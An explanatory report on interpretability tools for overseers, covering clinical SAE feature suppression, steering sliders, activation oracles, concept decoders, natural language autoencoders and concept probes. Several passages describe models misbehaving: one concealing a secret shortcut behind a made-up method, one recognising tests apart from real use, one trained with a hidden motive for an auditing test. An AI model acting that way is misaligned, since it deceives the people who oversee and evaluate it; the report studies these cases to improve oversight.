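Labels matter more when an engineer uses them to decide what a model may learn from. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) studies models that read intensive-care patients' discharge notes and predict death within 30 days of discharge. About 1,830 of the 49,832 notes were for patients who died in that period. Such a model can pick up on section markers, line breaks or the placeholders that replace names, which may reflect how a hospital writes its notes rather than how ill the patient is.

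Mu and Chen trained SAEs on two clinical language models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to describe each feature from its ten strongest examples, assign it to a category, and classify it as related or unrelated to mortality, and they repeated this three times. They suppressed a feature only if all three runs classed it as an artefact of formatting or de-identification and as unrelated to mortality. In most settings, just under half of the features that at least one run had classed as an artefact met this rule. Mu and Chen set these features to zero and then trained the later layers on the result.

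The rule guards against an error in a single run, but not against one that the same model makes every time. Mu and Chen list review by clinicians as future work. Gemini also classed between 71% and 80% of all features as related to mortality, which suggests that its standard was loose.

To link features to diagnoses, Gemini proposed five search terms for each feature, and software looked them up in ICD-10-CM, the American version of the code list. Gemini could choose only from the codes that came back, so it could not invent one, though it could still choose a poor match. The main results present feature 6730 as "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, and as one of the strongest signs of approaching death. The appendix describes the same feature as the worsening of symptoms or the appearance of new ones, and the example text is "temp > 101.5, worsening pain", which reads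 like standard advice on when to call a doctor. The feature's other code is for a flare-up of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, so the word "exacerbation" probably produced both matches.

Some features have odd effects even when their descriptions seem fine. In the appendix, the feature that most strongly pushes the model's prediction towards death responds to a soft abdomen, often with normal bowel sounds. This is a reassuring finding, although the feature's code is for abnormal bowel sounds. The shorter list in the main text omits this feature. A feature for clinical improvement also pushes the prediction towards death, possibly because doctors record improvement mainly in patients who have been very ill. A clinician would probably approve both features from their labels alone, but would question them after seeing the direction of their effects.

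The table shows AUC for one of the SAE types. The older notes come from MIMIC-III, an earlier collection that the researchers did not use to train the mortality models.

| Model and layer | Newer notes: ordinary training | Newer notes: suppression | Older notes: ordinary training | Older notes: suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.826 | 0.842 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.843 | 0.803 | 0.828 |
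| Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.853 |
| Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.843 |

Suppression helped in three of the four rows on both sets of notes, but this is not much evidence of robustness. In three of the four rows, the model with suppression lost slightly more AUC than the ordinary one when moved to the older notes. Both collections also come from the same hospital, and Mu and Chen say that the comparison is not a test of distribution shift. F1 at a fixed cut-off improved more, from 0.20 to 0.30 in the last row, but none of the F1 gains in the main results was statistically significant once each model had a cut-off chosen on validation data.

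Deleting the visible artefacts from the notes, which needs no SAE at prediction time, did almost as well in the first row (0.855) but worse in the others. The best support for the labels comes from a separate test on ClinicalBERT, in which blocking features labelled as artefacts improved the predictions and blocking the same number labelled as related to mortality made them worse. So the labels predict something about the effect of blocking, at least for whole groups of features. Blocking a third group, chosen at random, would have shown how much of the improvement depended on the labels.

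### Eight engineers with a slider

An overseer could also try interventions personally. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers try them in sessions of about 40 minutes. None took part as an expert in a field such as medicine, and seven had never used steering. They worked with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. In one task they had to find that writing visible in the picture misled the model, and in the other that the model gave women lower-status job titles than men.

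The participants first saw a list of features ranked by attribution, with a description and example images for each. Then they got a slider that could turn a feature off, leave it unchanged or double it. All eight corrected the wrong predictions in both tasks, after an average of 2.1 attempts in the first and 1.5 in the second. Seven mostly turned off suspicious features. One participant fixed the first fault after four attempts without recognising what it was.

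That last case suggests that a successful fix doesn't prove a slider's label is right, because anyone who keeps moving sliders until the answer changes will probably find one that works. Before they had the slider, two of the eight participants expressed strong trust in the explanations because the explanations seemed plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded. This is a better basis, but the responses came from only a couple of images, and the participants had no random control to compare them with. Only one participant correctly understood what the slider did.

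Seven participants named at least one risk:

- Three worried that changing one feature would disturb others.
- Three pointed out that fixing one image does not show that the fix works elsewhere.
- Two thought that steering too hard could make the model worse overall.

One suggested showing a score for the effect on the whole model next to the effect on the image. Labarta and colleagues also note that both faults were easy to see in the pictures, and that everyone first used the slider after practising without it. The study therefore can't show that steering helps people find subtler faults, or that a radiologist would use the slider in the same way.

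### An intervention report for the chest drain

A fuller report for the radiologist in the invented case on turning off feature 4,117 could look like the table below, which also uses invented numbers. The right-hand column gives the kind of objection that each entry should allow the radiologist to raise.

| | What the engineer reports | What the radiologist might object |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | "I turned off a signal inside the model that is usually strong when a chest drain is visible. The X-ray itself stayed the same." | "This patient also has air under the skin. How do you know the signal isn't for that?" |
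| By how much | "I removed all of the signal, which altered the model's internal state by 15%. Removing half of it lowered the estimate to 0.63." | "Does the model ever reach that state with a real patient?" |
| Intended effect | "The estimate of pneumothorax fell from 0.82 to 0.35. It fell by 0.31 on average in 100 other patients with a drain and a pneumothorax." | "Those drains may have been in different places, or the collapses larger. Show me the patients whose estimate hardly moved." |
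| Side effects | "The estimate of fluid around the lung fell from 0.40 to 0.22. The estimate of an enlarged heart did not change." | "We drain fluid as well as air. That looks like the same fault in a second diagnosis." |
| Random control | "I made 200 random changes of the same size. They moved the estimate by 0.02 on average and by 0.07 at most. Turning down 20 other active signals by the same amount lowered it by 0.19 at most." | "Were any of those signals for other devices, such as a pacemaker?" |

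The report has two controls because Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that random directions had weaker effects than real features of the same size. Almost any feature, including the drain feature, might have looked important if the engineer had compared it only with random directions. The report also includes a half-strength result because testing at a single strength can miss a reversal, although a thorough engineer would also amplify the signal.

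None of the objections requires knowledge of vectors, and the engineer can act on most of them. To test the one about air under the skin, the engineer could collect 20 X-rays that show the air but no drain and 20 that show a drain but no air. If the signal were strong on 17 of the first group and 18 of the second, it would be responding to both, and "chest drain" would be the wrong name for what the engineer turned off. The fall from 0.82 to 0.35 would still be correct, but the engineer would have to rewrite the first row, and the radiologist could no longer attribute the whole fall to the drain.

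## Models that describe activations in free text

An engineer had to write every sentence of that report, whereas an activation reader produces text from an activation automatically. The main activation readers all work on language models, because they produce the words with the model's own layers or a copy of them. An engineer couldn't attach one directly to an image classifier like the one in the invented case, but could use one on a language model that drafts radiology reports or summarises patients' notes.

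### Single words, and answers to questions

The logit lens is the simplest way to read an activation as text. It applies the language model's output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It needs no training, but it gives only single tokens. Partway through a sentence about a collapsed lung, the list might be "tube, drain, left, chest, insertion", and a radiologist would have to guess how the words relate.

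An activation oracle, a copy of the language model with light extra training, answers questions about activations instead. The engineer inserts an activation at a placeholder in the oracle's prompt and adds a question, such as "Is the user a doctor?" The training examples are questions with known answers, for instance about a hidden instruction that the original model had received. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles for four models, trained on about a million examples. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion, which is little compute by the standards of the field.

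The question can mislead the oracle by supplying a topic to write about. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, reading an activation from a query about bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names. Their training used a single narrow set of questions, which probably made this worse. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

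### Answers through a short list of concepts

In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an encoder much like that of an SAE compares each activation with 32,768 directions and keeps the 16 strongest. A decoder, another lightly retrained copy of the language model, receives only those 16 and a question. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't choose directions to suit it. The two parts are first trained together on ordinary web text, with the encoder receiving the activations for 16 tokens and the decoder predicting the next 16. The decoder is then trained to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user.

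This design lets an overseer look up which concepts were active when the decoder gave a surprising answer. Llama 3.1, the model under study, refused 50 harmful requests, typically citing the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, about half of its answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the strongest concepts had a label that covers legal or formal contexts, but also full stops and references to future events. How much this concept's activity supports the answers about liability depends on how often it is active on harmless requests.

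An answer about arithmetic has better support. Llama 3.1 often gets decimals wrong, for instance answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. About 30% of the decoder's answers mentioned times and dates, and concepts related to dates were among the strongest in over 90% of cases. An earlier study had corrected this error by suppressing neurons related to dates, so the decoder's answers agree with the result of an intervention.

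The list also loses information. In another test, Huang and colleagues asked the model for very large prime numbers and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked the model directly how it had found the number, it usually made up a clever mathematical method. The decoder's answers often revealed the shortcut, most often in the version that bypassed the list and received the full activations. An overseer who wants to trace answers to a few concepts may have to accept worse answers.

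### Text that has to rebuild the activation

Oracles and concept decoders answer questions, so an overseer needs to know what to ask. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work mostly at the AI company Anthropic, built NLAs for three of its Claude models. Each consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer V receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z, usually four or five short passages.
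- The reconstructor R keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z and produces a list of numbers, ĥ = R(z).

Training aims to make ĥ close to h, so the reconstruction loss is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between them. Both vectors are first scaled to length 1, so the text doesn't need to convey the original length of h. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write texts that lead to a small error.

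The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average error of the NLA) / (average error when always answering with the mean activation)

If always predicting the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1, and the Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require z to be readable, or even to be about h. Two additions keep it in English. The first is a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each one stopped. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE kept rising. The second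 addition is a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from what they were after the warm start. The fluent style of the explanations therefore comes from Claude's guesses about what a language model might be thinking.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the two copies had developed a hidden code. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

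NLAs take a lot of compute. Training one for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for every activation. Each NLA also covers only one layer.

### Editing the text to change the output

Since the reconstructor turns text into an activation, a person can design an intervention by editing a sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model plans its rhyme in advance. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. The reconstructor then turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them, Δ,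 became a steering direction:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With enough strength, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". Steering succeeded about half the time, with endings such as "a ferocious mouse". Some of the other lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on this model.

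The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering may just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for an odd number, the model nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference, odd answers became more common, and the effect was larger than with a random direction. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

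In principle, a doctor could write such an edit without knowing what a vector is, for example by changing "a chest tube is in place" to "there is no chest tube". The engineer would still need the controls from the chest-drain report.

### Russian replies to English questions

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The word does not seem to have caused the switch, because the explanations of the model's activations referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne".

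Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted how often the explanations mentioned each language in five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language. Mentions of the reply's language appeared long before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The explanations suggested that the model represented the user as someone whose first language was not English. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

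This is the best example of what a reader can add, because nobody would have thought to ask an oracle whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. The confirmation also didn't depend on the NLA, since anyone can read a mismatched prompt and answer. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would show whether they were the whole cause.

### Invented details

Explanations also contain false statements, which researchers call confabulations. One explanation of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another explanation, for a passage on Korean history, named a historical source that the passage didn't mention.

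Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model extract the checkable claims from explanations and compare them with the original text. Claims about themes, such as "historical records of the Joseon dynasty", were more often right than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were at least related to the text. A claim that also appeared in the explanations for neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true than one that appeared only once. False claims were common, and further training did not make them rarer. The researchers therefore advise reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur.

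That advice is less useful in a hospital than it sounds. An explanation may be right that a note concerns a chest procedure, but a doctor can see that from the note. Explanations often get specific details wrong, and the side of the body, the drug and the dose are details of that kind. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbalizer can repeat a mistake across them.

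*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites two other evaluations of NLAs. One found that nearly every explanation contained a claim that its context contradicted. The other concluded that the openly released NLAs mostly summarise the input. An overseer can easily check claims about the input by rereading the prompt, but cannot check claims about what the model is doing with the input that way, and needs those most.

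### What a good reconstruction proves

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstruction score is no help with such claims. A good score shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, but a text can do that and still misdescribe what the activation does.

In the invented case's sentence, "A chest tube is in place on the right side, which suggests pneumothorax," the first half largely identifies the activation and the second describes how the model uses that finding. Changing the second half to "which the model disregards" would lead a radiologist to the opposite conclusion, but it would change the score only as far as the new words move ĥ, which may be hardly at all.

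Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, so the reconstruction score seems to track truth slightly. But deleting a false claim related to the text also worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score depends on closeness to the right topic, and that true claims do well because they tend to be closest. The trends were noisy, and all the claims were about the input.

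More direct evidence comes from an experiment by Zhang and Turner, described by Denamganaï, in which two NLAs had nearly the same FVE but differed about tenfold in the share of their claims that a judge model rated plausible. One NLA, given a warm start with implausible explanations, ended up with an FVE of 0.68 and 0.7% plausible claims. The other, a standard NLA, had an FVE of 0.70 and 7.6% plausible claims. Reinforcement learning had lowered the standard NLA's share of plausible claims to that level from 21% after the warm start.

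Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't rely on the score alone. Their most systematic outside check concerns evaluation awareness, meaning that a model represents its situation as a test. They counted how often explanations mentioned being tested and then varied the situation in three ways:

- They compared test prompts with real use. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, explanations indicated awareness on 26% of problems in a well-known coding test and on less than 1% of real conversations.
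- They steered the model towards or away from a direction for "being tested", and the rate rose or fell accordingly.
- They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, and the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. They point out that a state that tracks artificial-sounding prompts, or the layout of a benchmark, would have changed in the same way, so they think the experiments don't establish that the model believes it is being tested. They similarly argue that steering in the reward experiment shows that the state affects the answer, but that the state could represent an instruction rather than a belief about rewards.

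In an auditing test, an AI agent had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. NLAs can evidently produce leads worth following, but the researchers already knew the answer because they had planted the motive.

I think the argument against the score holds, though that doesn't make the explanations false.

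An explanation therefore needs support from another source, such as training data or an intervention. Šekrst and Geld note that this support is easiest to get for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden motives, which the tool is meant to find.

### Lineups of true and false accounts

Denamganaï makes the case against the score mathematically and then measures what a person reading the explanations could learn from them. The mathematical part imagines a consistent relabelling σ of everything the verbalizer writes, for example one that swaps "left" and "right". If the reconstructor undoes the swap before reading, then

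(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

The round trip and every reconstruction score are the same as before, but a surgeon who reads "left" now has the wrong side. Even the highest score therefore can't guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. This example shows that such a mismatch is possible, not that training usually produces it, and the warm start and penalty both make it less likely.

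Denamganaï tested the released NLAs for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B on 96 real conversations and Gemma-3-12B on 93. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts, such as one saying that the user asks about trademark rules. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", and up to eight with two claims changed. A judge model read the NLA's explanation and had to pick the true account from among the one-claim versions, and separately from among the two-claim versions.

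The false versions can give themselves away by their wording, so a judge may do better than chance without any evidence. To allow for this, Denamganaï repeated each test with an explanation from a different conversation and used the result as a floor:

gain = (AUC − floor) / (1 − floor)

For Qwen, the judge's AUC was 0.615 and the floor was 0.563, so the gain was 0.052/0.437, or 12%. The table shows Qwen's gains with the true account in its original wording and after a model reworded it.

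| Method and evidence | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the conversation | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Judge reading the explanation | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Reconstructor comparing the explanation with each account | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Linear probe on the activation | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The last two gains in the right-hand column are too small to distinguish from zero. With Gemma's explanations, the judge gained 26% and 25%. The same judge was much better at identifying which of several conversations an explanation came from (an AUC of 0.857 for Qwen). So the explanations convey what a conversation is about, but they rarely include enough detail to rule out a similar false account. This fits the finding that themes are more reliable than details.

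The other methods did no better. The judge gained 19% from an activation oracle's answers on Gemma, and at most 7% from the logit lens on either model. The oracle was at a disadvantage because it received only the prompt "Describe this text" and read a layer it had not been trained on.

Private conventions between verbalizer and reconstructor don't explain the low gains. Gemma's reconstructor worked about as well on Qwen's explanations as Qwen's own reconstructor did. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor had a 12-point advantage over Qwen's, but only with the original wording.

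The comparison with the conversation is somewhat biased against NLAs. A model reading the conversation had filtered the lineups, so a similar judge reading the same conversation was bound to do well. Each explanation also came from a single activation near the end of the conversation, and the probe's weak result suggests that some details may be missing from that activation or hard to extract. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend comparing explanations across several tokens, which was not done in this test. Still, an overseer who can read the conversation has little reason to read the explanation for facts of this kind.

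### A hint that changed the answer

A reader would be more valuable for facts that the conversation doesn't reveal. Denamganaï tested one such fact, whether a hint changed the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Each prompt included a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option D. In some cases, the model chose B without the hint and switched to D with it. In others, the hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The two kinds of conversation look alike, and only a run without the hint shows which is which.

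The information was in the activation, since linear probes could tell the two cases apart with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.73 for Qwen on two sets of questions, and 0.76 and 0.87 for Gemma. But none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question and its topic, and said that an answer was due. No method that used the explanations gained more than 8%.

This is close to the radiologist's question of whether the drain changed the estimate. The model may have used the drain even if an explanation leaves it out.

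This result need not conflict with the secret shortcuts that the concept decoder revealed, because Huang and colleagues gave their decoder activations from the whole user message, including the shortcut itself, and asked directly about shortcuts. Denamganaï read one activation just before the answer, without asking a question. Explanations of earlier tokens might mention a hint, but that would not show that the hint had changed the answer.

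### Reading the directions of features

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to label SAE features. The usual labelling procedure requires running the model on a large amount of text for every new dictionary. *SAEVerbalizer* skips this step. It adds a feature's direction to a language model's internal state while the model reads a fixed prompt, and the model writes a label with no other information about the feature.

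To teach the model to do this, they retrained the layers after the point of injection on up to 48,000 features with existing labels. They compared its labels for new features with the existing ones, using a language model to judge whether the two agreed. For the best version, built on a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the labels agreed for 52% of features whose existing labels met the standard for training and 56% of those that met a stricter standard. Agreement was 80.5% on 200 features from the start of the dictionary, which the dictionary's training favours. Without retraining, the same model's agreement was less than 3%. Agreement was also much lower for smaller models and for later layers.

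The model could also label features from a second dictionary for the same layer, with agreement between 56% and 66%. It labeled combinations of features sensibly too. For example, when a feature for love and enthusiasm and one for coffee were injected together, it produced the label "love of coffee".

A new label can agree with the existing one and still be wrong. Meng and colleagues trained their model to reproduce existing labels, which came from each feature's strongest examples and so may be too narrow or too broad. They also tested only features whose existing labels had passed a quality filter. In a few selected cases, the new label looks better than the existing one. For example, one feature is strongest on the word "forever" in all sorts of contexts, and the new label is "forever" where the existing one was "lasting, enduring, eternal states".

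*SAEExplainer* (2026), developed at the same time by other researchers, takes a similar approach but also trains the model on preferences between labels. Either method could reduce the work of labeling a new dictionary. Researchers would still need to test the labels on new inputs and check them against the effects of steering.

### Medicine, chemistry and law

None of these studies reports testing whether a reader describes specialist medical, chemical or legal content correctly. Some prompts did contain such content, including a chemistry question about identifying a compound from its NMR spectrum (a measurement of how its hydrogen atoms respond in a magnetic field). That question was part of a test for evaluation awareness, so the researchers scored the explanations for signs that the model recognised a test. One explanation from this set of questions mentioned an "Indian chemistry exam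 format". A chemist would want to know whether the model had picked up the signal that distinguishes one form of the compound from the other.

Specialist content may also make it harder to notice when a model trained to describe activations reports its own knowledge instead of the knowledge of the model under study. Denamganaï cites a study by Li and colleagues, who found that such models often do this. The verbalizer in an NLA starts as a copy of the model under study, so it has the same medical knowledge. If it writes "A chest tube is in place on the right side, which suggests pneumothorax", the mention of pneumothorax could come from the activation or from the many medical texts in which chest tubes and collapsed lungs occur together, and a radiologist would find the sentence reasonable either way.

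## Matching features to professional terms, and concepts that have no term

A radiologist can avoid some of this doubt by choosing the term first, so that nobody has to invent a label afterwards. The radiologist marks which X-rays show a chest tube, and an engineer finds the direction in the model's activations that separates those X-rays from the rest. That direction may still respond to something other than what the radiologist meant by "chest tube".

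### From labelled cases to a direction

A linear probe finds such a direction by training a weighted sum of the activation's entries:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for images with a tube and close to 0 for the others. The model under study does not change. Scaling w to length 1 gives a concept activation vector v. Been Kim and colleagues introduced this technique in 2018.

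If the probe sorts new X-rays correctly, the activation contains enough information to recognise a tube. The later layers may still ignore that information. To measure the concept's effect on the output y, Kim and colleagues use a slope:

S = ∇y(h)·v

Here ∇y(h) is the gradient, the list of the output's slopes at h, one for each entry of h. S is the change in the output from steering a tiny amount along v, divided by that amount. If h has two entries with slopes of 0.10 and 0.05, and v = (0.6, 0.8), then S = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. A step of 0.1 along v would raise the estimate by about 0.01.

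Kim and colleagues summarize a class of images by the share for which S is positive. If S is positive on 90 of 100 pneumothorax images, the share is 0.90. The share would still be 0.90 if every slope were a thousand times smaller, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

Steering a model along a probe's direction can have a tiny effect even when the probe is excellent. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, trained a small model that writes molecules as SMILES text. They probed it for valence capacity, the number of further bonds an atom can form, and the best probe was right 99.08% of the time. They then steered along the probe's direction at points where the model had to choose a bond. At the largest strength they report, the raw score for a triple bond rose by 0.047 and the score for a single bond fell by 0.007.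 A chemist would expect changes in those directions, but a rise of 0.047 increases the odds of a triple bond by only about 5%, and the model's choice rarely changed.

A direction also depends on the examples used to find it. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed in 2023 that different sets of examples can lead to inconsistent conclusions about the same model.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Koh and colleagues proposed a stricter arrangement in 2020, the concept bottleneck model. Experts choose the terms before training. The first part of the model gives each term a score c, and the second part computes the output from those scores alone. In the simplest version,

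log-odds of the diagnosis = b + a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₖcₖ

Changing the score for one term from c to c′ changes the log-odds by exactly a(c′ − c). A doctor can therefore see how much "chest tube" contributed, or correct a wrong score and get a new output, as dermatology clinicians did in one trial.

The arithmetic is exact, but the score may carry information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call leakage. Suppose an engineer trains both parts together and counts a tube score as correct whenever it is on the right side of 0.5. The model can then vary the score on either side of 0.5 to encode other information. It might give 0.95 to patients with a tube and a collapsed lung, and 0.60 to patients with a tube and a normal lung. Both scores count as correct, but if the tube's weight is 4, the difference of 0.35 adds 1.4 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by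 about four. A radiologist who sets the score to zero to see the estimate without the tube also removes evidence about the lung.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 prevents this kind of leak but often makes the model less accurate. An engineer can test for the leak by taking only patients with a tube and checking whether the tube score predicts which of them have a collapsed lung. If it does, the score contains information beyond whether a tube is present.

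### Twenty-six legal factors

Trade-secret law already has a vocabulary that features could be matched to. In the 1990s, legal researchers drew 26 "factors" from decided cases for a teaching program called CATO. Each factor is a typical pattern of facts that favours one side. For example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement and weaker if the plaintiff took no security measures.

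In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for all 26 factors in three small language models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. One AI model wrote passages of two to four sentences, a second labelled them, and a third settled disagreements. This produced 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without any. Blind human review confirmed the labels on 217 of 220 passages. Zhang and Ashley averaged the activations over each passage and trained classifiers on about half of the passages.

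Linear probes reached an AUC between 0.998 and 1.000 on the other half for every factor in every model. The researchers then restricted the classifier to a few SAE features. The table shows the average AUC over the 26 factors at the middle of the three layers they tested.

| What the classifier received | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random features | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
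| The best single feature | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| The five best features | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

At the best layer for each factor, single features scored between 0.86 and 1.00. Zhang and Ashley chose the features using the training passages, so the scores aren't inflated by searching the dictionary for features that happen to fit the test passages. However, they chose the layer using the test passages, which inflates the scores a little.

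Zhang and Ashley also trained a classifier that used no language model activations. It counted single words and pairs of adjacent words, giving more weight to those that are rare across the passages, and it too separated the passages almost perfectly. An AUC of 1.000 from the activations is therefore no evidence that the models represent a legal idea, because a model's activations are bound to contain the words it has just read, and those words were enough to separate these passages. A lawyer would want to know whether the probe still works when the wording is misleading, for instance when the company that locked its files away is the defendant and not the plaintiff. Zhang and Ashley propose such tests, and tests on real court opinions, as future work.

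Two of the factors show how fine the distinctions can be. One applies when the plaintiff's information *could be* reverse-engineered, meaning that someone could learn it by taking the product apart, and the other applies when the defendant *did* reverse-engineer it. Both help the defendant, the first because it concerns how secret the information was and the second because it concerns how the defendant got it. A defendant who bribed an employee for the information can point only to the first.

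In Qwen3-1.7B, feature 20148 at layer 7 is the best single feature for both factors, with an AUC of roughly 0.95 for each. A lawyer who saw it labeled "was reverse-engineered" could conclude that the model had detected something the defendant did, when the passage mentioned only a possibility.

The AUC would barely reflect this confusion. When Zhang and Ashley test a factor, they leave out passages whose own factors imply it. A product that was reverse-engineered could be reverse-engineered, so the test for "could be" leaves out the "was" passages and never requires telling the two apart. The test for "was" does require it, but "could be" passages make up only about 3 or 4% of its negative examples. A score that ranked "was" passages above those for every other factor, but did no better than chance against "could be" passages, would still have an AUC of about 0.98.

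The full probes must do better than that. An AUC of 0.998 means that they rank "was" above "could be" more than 90% of the time, even if all their errors involved this pair. It is unknown whether they rely on anything more than the presence of words like "could". The study also didn't change any activations, so it doesn't show whether the models use any of these features when they answer a legal question.

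### Substructures in molecules

Chemists have a vocabulary that software can apply automatically through SMARTS, a query language for molecules written as text. For example, the pattern Cl finds chlorine atoms, and N=[N+]=[N-] finds azides, groups of three nitrogens in a row. An engineer can run thousands of such patterns over a collection of molecules and check which features switch on where a pattern matches.

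Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic, whose ablations turned a carbonyl group into a pentyl chain, report the best F1 for each of 14 chemical groups, both among the 6,144 features of their SAE and among the 768 raw entries of the activation. The last column below gives the F1 of answering "yes" for every molecule. It was calculated for this report, not taken from their paper, using how common each group is in their training data.

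| Group | Share of molecules | Best feature | Best raw entry | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alkyl carbon | 88.3% | 0.945 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Carbonyl | 51.2% | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.677 |
| Hydroxyl | 39.6% | 0.838 | 0.654 | 0.567 |
| Chloride | 21.3% | 0.802 | 0.533 | 0.351 |
| Thiol | 1.0% | 0.900 | 0.135 | 0.019 |
| Nitrate | 0.1% | 1.000 | 0.056 | 0.002 |

The F1 of 0.945 for alkyl carbon means almost nothing, because a detector that flagged every molecule would do nearly as well. The large gaps are at the bottom, partly because of how F1 treats rare groups. Suppose a raw entry catches 90% of nitrates and wrongly flags 10% of everything else. Among a million molecules, of which 1,000 are nitrates, it would find 900 and raise 99,900 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.018, even though it contains a lot of information about nitrates. A feature that is exactly zero on most molecules avoids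 the false alarms, which makes it easier for a chemist to read, but the raw activation contains more information about nitrates than its F1 of 0.056 suggests.

### The best of several thousand

As with MedSAE, the comparison also gives the features more chances to score well by luck, here eight times as many. If features had nothing to do with chemistry and each were scored on 20 molecules with a group and 20 without it, their AUCs would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. By luck alone, the best of 768 such features would typically reach about 0.78, and the best of 6,144 about 0.83. On 40 new molecules, these top features would average 0.5.

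Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic report the highest score from any of five test splits, which further increases the role of luck. For a group as rare as nitrate, a split of 2,000 molecules would contain about two examples, and a perfect score on two examples can easily happen by chance. Luck can't plausibly explain every gap in the table, but it makes the exact values hard to trust. The researchers themselves say the comparison needs stronger baselines.

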